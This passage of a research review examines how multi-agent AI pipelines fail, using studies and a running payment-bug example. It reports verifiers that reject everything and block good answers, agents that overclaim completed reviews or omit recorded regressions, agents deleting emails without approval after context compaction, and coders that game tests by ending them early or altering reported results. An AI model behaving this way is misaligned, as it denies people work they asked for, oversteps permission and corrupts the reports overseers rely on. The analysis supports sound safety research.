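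*VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well models write programs that check an agent's work. For each model, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every case in their task, good or bad. A count of caught faults would give these programs full marks, but the benchmark's balanced score gives them zero. These percentages don't explain why the programs reject everything, since a single broken check would have the same effect as an impossibly strict standard.

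*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A planner splits the question, two searchers look for evidence, a verifier reviews what they found, and a summariser writes the answer. In the paper's example, the searchers have already found a good answer, but the verifier keeps rejecting it and sending them back for more rounds, which wastes effort and can turn a success into a failure.

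Shen, Gong and colleagues attribute this to the verifier overweighting "its own goal of admitting only answers beyond doubt". This is their interpretation. They give one example, report no measured rate, and don't test whether a different goal would change the verifier's verdicts. The agents used a 7-billion-parameter model, so the verifier may have been unable to tell when the evidence was sufficient. The example shows a role working against the system goal, but it doesn't establish metric gaming.

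Their remedy is a supervising agent that sees the original question and every handoff. It first makes a yes-or-no judgement, in under 0.3 seconds, about whether stepping in would make much difference to the final answer. If a yes is likely enough, it reasons for about 30 seconds, then either attaches a note for the next agent or returns the work to the sender with an explanation.

To train the supervisor, the researchers took situations from the middle of earlier runs and tried several interventions in each. They let the team finish each time and compared the final answers with those from runs without an intervention. The quick judgement learned to identify situations where interventions changed the result most, and the slower step learned which interventions improved it. The reward depended on the final answer, so finding more problems did not by itself increase it.

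Without supervision, the five-role team took 9.2 turns per task and averaged 42.49 on seven sets of questions, with a score based on how closely its answers matched the reference answers.

| Supervisor | When it stepped in | Change in score | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | About a quarter of turns | −1.04 | 13.5 |
| Untrained | Every handoff | −7.14 | 24.1 |
| Trained | About a quarter of turns | +3.90 | 10.4 |
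| Trained | Every handoff | +5.34 | 11.9 |

Like the overcautious verifier, the untrained supervisor added work and made the answers worse, so adding a second checker to correct an overcautious one can backfire. Most of the trained supervisor's gains came on questions that need several facts. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, stepping in at every handoff gave lower scores than no supervision.

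The researchers also trained an ordinary verifier on the same final-answer reward and placed it after a single search agent. The verifier lowered the average score by about 1.1 points before training and raised it by about 2.2 points after. This suggests that rewarding a verifier for the final result can make it more useful, but the training may have improved its skill as well as its priorities.

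### Checkers that learn to accept

A reward can also push checkers towards approval. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's work over repeated rounds. A rule allowed them to accept work only if they had seen their partner's complete log, but the log was always too long for the messages they could send. They could therefore follow the rule only by rejecting the work, while the reward usually favoured accepting it.

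Pairs that never received a reward kept to the rule. Among pairs that had begun accepting each other's work, most continued even after being notified that the reward had stopped. The habit depended on the agents' memory of earlier rounds, and it ended when Cahyono wiped that memory. Nobody had retrained the agents, so their weights had not changed. In a pipeline that stores past reviews, a reviewer may therefore keep giving bad verdicts after its metric is corrected.

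The habit also ended when Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs. The agents then read them and rejected almost all the faulty work he had planted. The experiment used one game, a small number of pairs and a rule that agents broke whenever they passed any work, so it doesn't show how often reviewers in real pipelines pick up such a habit. But if the payment reviewer has to check a log that the handoff always cuts short, the owners should fix the handoff before they adjust the reviewer's score.

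## Summarisers that leave out what matters

Before a release, the payment team's owners read only the summariser's note, so a warning omitted from it can't affect their decision. Agents inside a pipeline face the same problem. An orchestrator usually gets a short report instead of a full record of what a worker did, and an agent on a long job has to shorten its own history to keep going.

A brevity metric penalises caveats because they add words. Readers also tend to judge a summary on its fluency or on whether they like it, and a caveat that rarely matters scores poorly on both, even if it is the most valuable sentence the summary could include.

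### Why a valuable caveat scores badly

Suppose the note has room for three sentences and the summariser has four to choose from. Three report ordinary findings, such as which files changed, and each is worth 1 unit to the owners. The fourth is a caveat that nobody tested two identical orders. It matters in only 2% of releases, but in those it saves the shop 100 units in refunds and lost customers. Its average worth is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, twice that of any other sentence. A rater gives each ordinary finding a score of 1 and the caveat 0.1, because the caveat makes the work look unfinished.

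| Contents of the note | Value to the owners | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary findings | 3 | 3 |
| Two ordinary findings and the caveat | 4 | 2.1 |

The higher-scoring summary drops the caveat. Removing the three-sentence limit doesn't fix this if the score penalises length. With a penalty between 0.1 and 1 per sentence, the best-scoring summary keeps every ordinary finding and still drops the caveat.

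Raters are unlikely to learn from experience that the caveat is useful. If it matters in 2% of releases, the chance that it never matters in 20 releases is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so most raters who looked back over 20 notes would think it was padding.

### What would show that the metric caused the loss

Every summary leaves something out. The omissions can be random, or they can be selective because the model imitates the summaries it learned from. As with weak tests, a researcher can tell imitation from gaming only by varying what earns the score, while keeping the model, source and length limit fixed, and checking which facts the summaries keep.

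Showing that a summariser hides failures takes a second comparison. Researchers could give it two versions of the same log, one in which the test of identical orders passed and one in which it failed. If the summariser omits the failure more often than the pass, and the difference grows when its score depends on the reader's approval, the metric is the likely cause. None of the experiments described below made both comparisons. They show a good deal of loss, much of it selective, but don't establish that a role metric caused it.

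### Notes from one agent to the next

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what is lost in a handoff when agents have no incentive to leave things out. The study used 56 small text-based worlds, each with hidden rules that could be explained in 300 characters. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. With all six models, the chain of eight agents learned less than the single agent. After eight lives, it had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

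Changing agents did no harm in itself, because the loss disappeared when each new agent received the complete record. Most of the damage came from summarising summaries. Liu let the writer of each note read the record of every earlier life but kept the 300-character limit. For the two stronger of three models, this recovered most of the loss, and 70% to 82% of it on the worlds where the loss was largest. The share of a world's rules stated in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes rose from 24% to 47%.

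*MaxIM* (2026) trains a summariser by reinforcement learning. It proves that, under certain assumptions, if each update loses at most ε of the information needed for a prediction, *t* updates lose at most *t* × ε. The limit for ten handoffs is therefore ten times the limit for one, though actual losses may be smaller.

Liu's results are discouraging for one popular remedy, a form with required fields. He told the writers to record their evidence, to revise the note they had inherited, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but none of these instructions changed much. An agent can't enter a rule it hasn't worked out, and some rules can be seen only by comparing several lives. Writing each summary afresh from the record worked better but required more reading.

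In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied which details disappear by passing a 195-word news article through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. On average, 8.8 of 26 marked details survived. The city's name always survived, while hedges and claims had a half-life of one step. One hedge, a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase", could easily reach the end of the chain as a plain prediction, or not at all.

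The article contained only two hedges, so this is thin evidence about hedges in general. Another experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara makes it harder to conclude that summarisers inflate certainty. They wrote ten versions of one text, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and sent each through the same kind of chain. All ten ended up near 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. The tentative versions became firmer, but the confident ones became more tentative, and the most confident moved furthest. An incentive to impress readers would not explain why the summarisers toned down the confident versions. The shift looks more like a habit of style, and nobody was scoring the messages.

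People who read the relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts. A pipeline that scored summaries by readers' approval could therefore favour the ones that had lost more information.

### When an agent shortens its own history

When an agent's context window fills up, the program running the agent asks a model to summarise the work so far, deletes the original messages and continues from the summary. Engineers call this context compaction.

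Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In the payment request, the instruction to charge each order once belongs to the first group, and the instruction to leave the refund code alone belongs to the last. An agent can often recover what it is building from its files, but it can't recover a prohibition from them if the only record was a deleted message.

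Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. The first summary in a run dropped 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth dropped 1.93, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 rules per compaction, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Compacting earlier, and so more often, made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a team watching only those scores would not have seen that rules were disappearing.

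They hypothesise that a model writing such a summary optimises for what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the rules. That would fit a Goodhart effect, but they didn't vary any reward. The lost rules also don't explain when the cheating started, because agents that cheated began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the causation could run the other way, since an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

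*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to testing pressure for brevity. Chen gave agents workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked for something the rules prohibited. Seven models never broke a rule that was still in view. After their context was compacted, they broke rules in 30% of runs. When Chen cut the summary's word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. But a word limit isn't a score, and a summariser that deleted sentences at random would also lose more rules under a tighter limit, so the result doesn't show that the summariser was gaming anything.

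Chen also swapped summarisers between agents. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summary and in 53% when it continued from one by DeepSeek. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the difference is large. A team learns little about the pipeline by testing whether its coder obeys instructions unless the test includes the model that summarises the coder's history.

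When a summary drops an instruction, the agent may do things that are hard to undo. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was back in context.

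In larger tests, the summarisers kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Instructions were more likely to survive if users called them important or gave them late in the session, but neither method was reliable. Wang and colleagues got much better results by adding a small second model that reads only the user's messages and copies any standing instruction into a separate list, which the program attaches to the summary. The list kept 90–95% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Chen's version, which puts the rules back after every compaction, needed about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in his main experiment.

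A separate list probably works where a request to the summariser fails because the rules no longer compete with the task for space. But it protects only what somebody has stated as an instruction. Nobody tested two identical orders, and a program that copies the owners' instructions would never find that gap because it isn't an instruction.

### What agents tell people they have done

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service. Every set fitted in the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had been shown even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't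 mention the gap.

The prompts had asked the agents to report how they scoped the review, so asking for the information wasn't enough to get it. Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32.4% for reviews that touched every file. Reviews that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew to look further.

In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Coverage improved, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The experiment measured only what reached the user, so it does not show whether a worker overstated its reading or the coordinating agent dropped the worker's caveat. Each problem would need a different remedy.

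False reports are common in ordinary use as well. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also found that 69% of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them had overstated success. That share may be too high, because users are more likely to complain about a fix that doesn't work than about one that works better than promised. In one session, an agent said that its change ensured the database tables would exist, but its code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only when the user objected, so the false claim may well have been unintentional.

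*AgentSWE* (2026) provides a better check on the direction of reporting errors, because it compares reports with the record whether or not anybody complained. In the part where agents had to build or improve other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. One agent left out four regressions (things its changes had made worse) that it had recorded itself, an omission that is hard to attribute to ignorance.

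The errors therefore tend to favour what a satisfied reader would reward, but Smyth and colleagues say they didn't test whether reward caused them. The closest they come to citing a test is OpenAI's account of its model o3. OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and reported reducing these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The behaviour did change after the reward changed, though this is a developer's account of its own model. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

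Models also overstate results when they have no failure of their own to report. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions broader than the originals, such as a finding about a study's participants restated as a claim about people in general. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same medical articles.

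Asking for accuracy often made broad conclusions more common. On medical abstracts, the prompt raised the excess of summaries with broad conclusions from 45% to 60% for ChatGPT-4o and from 26% to 67% for DeepSeek, although it lowered the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 4%. Setting the models to their least random output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, which suggests that some of the problem is unrelated to incentives. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, and some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted, such as a switch from past to present tense, are mild.

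Losing a hedge does not always matter. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that shortening transcripts of Japanese videos mainly removed conversational hesitation, while formal expressions of uncertainty were more likely to remain.

### Checking a report against the record

Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log of what the agent did. It scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, so specifying what to check helped.

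The payment team could make such checks easier by requiring a link from each claim to the command output that supports it. The link has to lead to the right version of the code, and someone has to follow it. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. Salle and colleagues saved an agent's full history to disk and told the agent where to find it, but task scores didn't improve, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex did worse.

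Links help readers catch false claims but not omissions. A note can contain three true findings, all properly linked, and still not warn the owners about identical orders. Required fields could help if a program filled them in. The program could copy failed and skipped tests from the test log and list any condition in the owners' request that no test mentions, so the summariser couldn't leave them out.

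### Scoring a summary by the decisions it leads to

The other approach is to change what the summariser is rewarded for. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes a game in which one model summarises a passage and a listener has to answer a question from the summary alone. The summariser's reward depends on how accurate and complete the answer is, so a pleasant but uninformative summary receives little reward.

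The choice of questions matters a great deal. Suppose each question about a release note is asked as often as it matters in practice, and each right answer earns 1 point. The caveat about identical orders then earns 0.02 points per note, less than the 0.1 it got from the rater. It earns its true value of 2 points only if the score accounts for the harm a wrong decision causes.

For the payment team, a person or model could read the note and decide whether to release the fix. The summariser would lose 100 points whenever the reader released a version that turned honest customers away. Such cases are rare enough that about 13% of random samples of 100 releases would contain none, so the designers would have to plant some and weight them by their real frequency. They would also have to deduct points when a note led the reader to hold back a sound fix. Otherwise the summariser could score well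 by attaching a warning to everything, like the reviewer that rejects every change.

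## Constraints lost when a task is divided among roles

A release note can't warn the owners about a condition that none of the agents knew about. Suppose the planner splits their request about the payment bug into three subtasks, none of which mentions customers who really do want two identical orders:

- The coder should stop a second charge when a customer presses Pay twice.
- The tester should check that pressing Pay twice charges the card once.
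- The reviewer should confirm that the change stops double charges and leaves the refund code alone.

The planner leaves out the condition about identical orders, so the coder writes code that refuses any second charge of the same amount within a minute. The tests pass, the reviewer approves, and the shop turns away customers who want a second ticket. Every agent did its own part well, but no agent was responsible for the condition once the planner had left it out.

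The other agents can't easily notice the omission. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents given subtasks generally can't see the full task, so an orchestrator's mistakes in dividing the work affect everything they produce.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the wider problem constraint drift. A rule stated at the start loses force as it passes through delegation, memory and messages. In one of their examples, an instruction not to delete files outside the login code becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. They distinguish constraint drift from reward hacking, but the two can overlap. One of their five kinds of drift is an agent deleting a failing test before it reports success, which is reward hacking by most definitions.

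### Rules about what the agents do together

Some requirements are hard to assign to any one role because they concern the combined effect of several. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company where five customer-service roles deal with the same customer in turn. Each role can pay compensation up to its own limit, but the company caps the total at $40 per customer each quarter. If three roles each pay $15, the $45 total exceeds the cap, even if each payment is within its role's limit. Across ten models, the agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs.

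These agents could have looked up the company's policy and the customer's past payments. Under stronger performance pressure, they made larger payments and checked the payment history less often. They therefore lacked information partly because they didn't look it up.

In another simulation, an agent passed a question to a specialist with access to restricted records without finding out what the person asking was allowed to see. Restricted information reached that person in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked about the person's permissions but never did.

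Ma and colleagues then had a second set of agents diagnose and repair these workflows. After one repair passed the person's permissions along with the question, the specialist leaked nothing in 20 new runs, and the person still got a response every time. After a repair to the compensation workflow, there were no violations in 20 runs either. The retests used only one model. The repairs could add checks in code, so the results don't show that telling the agents the rules would have been enough.

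Agents also distort tasks when nobody has an incentive to. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Delegation* that delegating search questions did not consistently improve accuracy. When the orchestrator didn't already know the subject, delegation could lower accuracy substantially, while the same model did much better using the search tools itself. One recurring cause was that the delegated query no longer matched the original question.

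### AI organisations compared with single agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents respects ethical limits as well as the same model does alone. They define an AI organisation as several agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models.

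In ten of the twelve tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal. Each task drew on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and notes that its most profitable borrowers are often poorer households and people from certain minority communities, who refinance frequently or pay late fees. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing its own proposal.

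Language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on two scales. The business scale came from consulting competitions and favoured specific, fast and profitable plans. The ethics scale followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave, and covered matters such as discrimination, privacy and dignity.

In the other two tasks, a project manager divided software work among coders, who shared a codebase and approved each other's changes. In one task, the program had to recommend 50 news articles with as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5%, but the researchers had given false articles more views on average. In the other, it had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the program had to keep costs low without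 missing sepsis cases. The ethics score directly counted misinformation in the first task and missed sepsis cases in the second.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy tasks, the single agents' average ethics score was 2.92 points higher. Some of this gap came from refusals, which earn high ethics scores and were more common among single agents. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

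As a check on the AI graders, people rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They judged what each proposal would do if a company followed it, so cautious wording did not raise a proposal's score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations averaged 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap.

In one run of the bank task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed clearer fees and financial education instead. Its proposal scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A multi-agent organisation proposed using postcodes where households earn less than $45,000 to find profitable customers. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, and the organisation responded by planning documents to help the bank defend itself to regulators. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5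 for business.

### What happened inside the organisations

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the organisations did worse. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering ethics. A single agent saw the whole request and always reasoned explicitly about ethics.

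Objections also did not change the result. Agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails that raised concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. If some agents refused to take part, the others continued without them, so the final proposal was less likely to be a refusal.

In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

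In another run of the news task, the ranking code contradicted the documentation. The documented goal was to minimise misinformation, although the target was given as 20% instead of the 5% in the request. The ranking code scored each article by weighting its estimated misinformation at 70% and the program's confidence at 30%, then put the highest scores first. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommended articles, compared with 20% for a single agent that had subtracted a penalty for it.

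Shen and colleagues say that one agent wrote the documentation and another the ranking code, and that neither could see the other's work. But the coders shared a codebase, so either could presumably have opened the other's file. The faulty score doesn't include views, so the coder doesn't seem to have been pursuing them. The coder may have misunderstood what the list was for, since putting the most suspicious articles first would make sense for human moderators. The organisation still got more views than the single agent (4.1 million against 2.7 million) because false articles were more popular. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that the organisation had sacrificed accuracy for views.

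### How far the result extends

The gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings when Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the organisations' average score minus the single agents' average score, with all scores rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
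| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the organisations lost most of their business advantage along with their ethics penalty. On the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap between working alone and in a team stayed the same. Averages can also hide rare failures. Some Opus 4.5 organisations still produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two consultancy scenarios, one about a car plant and one about an election.

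Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap like Opus 4.1's, but the GPT models showed no consistent one. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, so a team had little room to do worse. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails or format them properly, and a single agent frequently produced the better business proposal. Claude's constitution is an odd standard for models that another company trained, so the researchers also graded the GPT proposals against OpenAI's Model Spec. By that standard, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios, including the bank's.

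The consultancy scores measure adherence to a developer's specification, which isn't the same as being ethical. The human ratings support the grades, but the raters were paid members of the public, not experts in ethics or law. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. The software scores avoid this problem because they count misinformation and missed cases directly. On those scores, the gaps for Opus 4.1 were about a third as large as in the consultancy.

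The researchers also chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, and they designed the software tasks so that no solution could fully satisfy both goals. The results show that dividing a task can make a model behave worse, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. A bug fix like the shop's doesn't involve this conflict, because a sound fix can meet all three of the owners' conditions.

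The explanation is less certain than the gap, because it rests mainly on reading transcripts. The researchers tried simple fixes based on review, but these didn't close the gap. That suggests adding reviews isn't enough, but it doesn't show that narrow subtasks caused the problem. Some other results fit the explanation only loosely. If narrow subtasks were the main cause, dividing the work more finely should lower ethics scores. But with Opus 4.1, the software organisations scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics whether they had two, four or eight agents, compared with about 0.95 for single agents. Structure also made little difference across 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and reporting lines.

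### Ignorance or a Goodhart effect

Agents in these organisations had role prompts but no role metrics, so the experiment can't show that agents sacrificed the whole task to raise their own scores. The business score rose while the ethics score fell, which looks like a Goodhart effect at the organisation level. But the single agents had the same business goal, so that goal alone can't explain why the organisations did worse on ethics.

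Dividing the work could still have increased the pressure from the business goal. On the sepsis task, most of the single agents the researchers classified used one simple prompting method, while the organisations tried a wider variety. A team that tries more methods and keeps the cheapest is more likely to find one that saves money by missing patients.

Ignorance doesn't explain every case either. The narrow specialists may not have thought about the whole request, but the agents who ignored an objection had received it, and the reviewer who approved the misinformation strategy had written a better strategy. They may have been deferring to colleagues or concentrating on their own work, without a score influencing them.

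An experiment could separate these causes by giving every role the full goal, changing only its metric, and measuring the final result. Comparing these runs with runs in which each role sees only its subtask would show how much not knowing the full goal contributes. In the payment example, the researcher would keep the models and the division of work the same and count how many finished fixes accept two identical orders. The figures below are invented.

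| What each role sees | No role metric | Score for completing its own subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Only its subtask | 40% | 40% |
| The owners' full request | 90% | 65% |

With no role metric, giving agents the full request raises the result from 40% to 90%, so ignorance of the goal accounted for 50 points. Among agents that know the goal, adding the metric lowers the result by 25 points, which is the Goodhart effect. If both figures in the bottom row were 90%, ignorance would be the whole explanation. If all four figures were 40%, the agents would probably lack the skill or be neglecting the condition for reasons unrelated to the metric.

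The score has to reach the agents through training, feedback or selection. Otherwise, the comparison will test only whether they respond to a sentence in a prompt. The role descriptions also have to stay the same, because an agent told that it is a tester might act like one whatever its score. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) separates these influences by varying whether agents have a stakeholder's identity and whether they see the full table of payoffs or have to infer it.

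### Experiments that come close

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave each of ten agents the full goal, which was to maximise the group's total revenue. The agents all ran the same model and had to complete tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information cost nothing, but each agent earned money only from the tasks it completed itself.

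GPT-5-mini reached only 39% of what perfect play would have achieved. It reached 95% when a program answered all requests for information, so it could do the tasks. It reached 19% when a program made all the requests and the agents had to answer them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% under the same conditions. Yadav and colleagues conclude that some models withhold information even though they gain nothing by doing so.

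That conclusion is less secure for o3-mini. Its result fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests, but it answered about 95% of requests when the agents made their own. The drop may be due to the number of requests rather than to o3-mini deliberately ignoring them.

A small bonus for each truthful answer improved the results of the models that had withheld information. This is close to the proposed test, since the agents already knew the goal and the group did better when the reward changed. The bonus might have simply reminded the agents that sharing mattered, but explicit instructions to share mainly helped a different group of models, those that had trouble carrying out the task. But withholding information never raised an agent's own score, so these agents were neglecting unrewarded work rather than gaming a metric.

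In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent could either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or give up that reward, plus a fee, to discover a hidden danger in its partner's case. Finding the danger guaranteed the team a success worth 1 point, which the two agents shared. Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied only the fee and the agent's share of the point.

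The agent gains by helping only when α is greater than 0.35 + k, where α is its share of the point and k is the fee. With a fee of 0.10, it needs more than 45% of the point. The team gains however the point is split, because it receives 1 point and gives up a total of 0.45.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private payoff almost exactly. It always helped when helping raised its payoff by 0.05 and never helped when helping lowered it by 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra did nearly the same. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. All four models almost always identified correctly which choice gave them the higher payoff, so misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't explain the difference.

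For Sol and Nemotron, changing an agent's reward changed whether the team succeeded, with the task and the value of success held fixed. Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, because Malenfant treats the private payoff as the agent's assigned objective, so an agent that refused to help was arguably following instructions. A model's behaviour in this set-up also may not carry over to other set-ups. In the full game, with no scripted partner, Fable paid to find the danger in 56% of cases with no fee and in none with a fee of 0.40.

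Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, tested how pressure to complete a task affects an orchestrator that has seen the whole request. They gave six models 49 harmful requests, first alone and then in pairs where one agent could delegate to another. In the pairs, the orchestrator's prompt also included this pressure. DeepSeek-V3.2 forwarded 32 of the requests with the harmful purpose intact, and 14 when the researchers removed the pressure. The orchestrator had the whole request in both cases, so missing information can't explain the change. GPT-5 forwarded one such request with the pressure and three without it, a difference too small to mean much.

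Delegation didn't make every model worse. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully complied with 20% of the harmful requests, but in a pair, the second agent fully carried out its instructions in 4% of cases. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek were 31% and 78%. These comparisons mix the effects of delegation and pressure, because the single agents' prompts didn't include the pressure. The figures for pairs can also overstate the harm, because they count instructions from which the orchestrator had removed the harmful purpose.

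None of these experiments ran the proposed test on a full set of planners, coders, testers and reviewers. The payment team could do the easier half of the test by copying the owners' request into every agent's prompt and running the same job again. If the crude fix disappears, the planner's subtasks were probably at fault; otherwise, the team would next have to change the criteria for passing the coder's work.

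## How one role's shortcut spreads through the pipeline

Giving every agent the owners' full request won't help much if a coder picks up a shortcut from another coder's work. Suppose the payment coder gets its fix released by interfering with how the shop's tests report results, and the orchestrator saves the change as an example of successful work. A month later, another coder assigned to add gift cards reads the saved change, sees that it passed, and may copy the interference along with the rest. The first coder worked in a loop that rewarded any pass, but the second may only be following what looks like the team's normal practice.

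In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Duke University, tested whether shortcuts spread like this. They trained two small models that cheated on coding tests, then had them work with 14 other models without this training.

### Two evaluators and a deliberately trained source

The study used two evaluators with the same test inputs. The lenient one used a common Python testing program, which runs the coder's code alongside the tests and loads any extra files the coder submits. The coder could therefore interfere with the testing, for example by ending it early or changing the reported results. The strict evaluator ran the solution separately, gave it each test input, and compared its answer with the expected one as text.

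Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it passed the lenient evaluator, failed the strict one, and contained one of three known kinds of interference. They required all three conditions because code that contains a trick may still solve the problem, and code can fail the strict evaluator for reasons unrelated to cheating. They inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label.

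That inspection could reveal false alarms but not missed hacks, and the definition excludes some hacks. A coder that recognises each test input and returns a stored answer passes both evaluators, so it isn't counted as a hack. In training, the study's Qwen models passed the strict evaluator mainly in this way. A coder that copies a trick but also solves the problem isn't counted either, so the figures below probably understate how often coders copied tricks.

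Hu and colleagues deliberately produced the cheating agents that started the spread, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They first trained both models on about 47,000 invented documents that described the tricks and called them misaligned. After some ordinary instruction training, they used reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard contest problems, with a reward for passing the lenient evaluator. The Qwen agent learned mainly to change the reported results, while the Gemma agent learned mainly to end the testing early.

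Both the documents and the reinforcement learning were necessary. When the researchers left out either one, confirmed hacks made up at most 2.1% of any model's submissions. The study therefore shows what may happen when a pipeline contains a coder like this, but not how many real pipelines contain one. Documentation for testing tools is public and developers do train coders on test results, so the combination is plausible. But an ordinary training set is unlikely to include so much material about these tricks.

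### Shared code and failed attempts

In the simplest experiment, a coder read three, five or ten of the source's passing submissions before writing its own. The examples solved other problems, so the coder couldn't copy the answer from them. The prompt described them as the team's previously passing solutions. The coder had one attempt at each of 163 problems.

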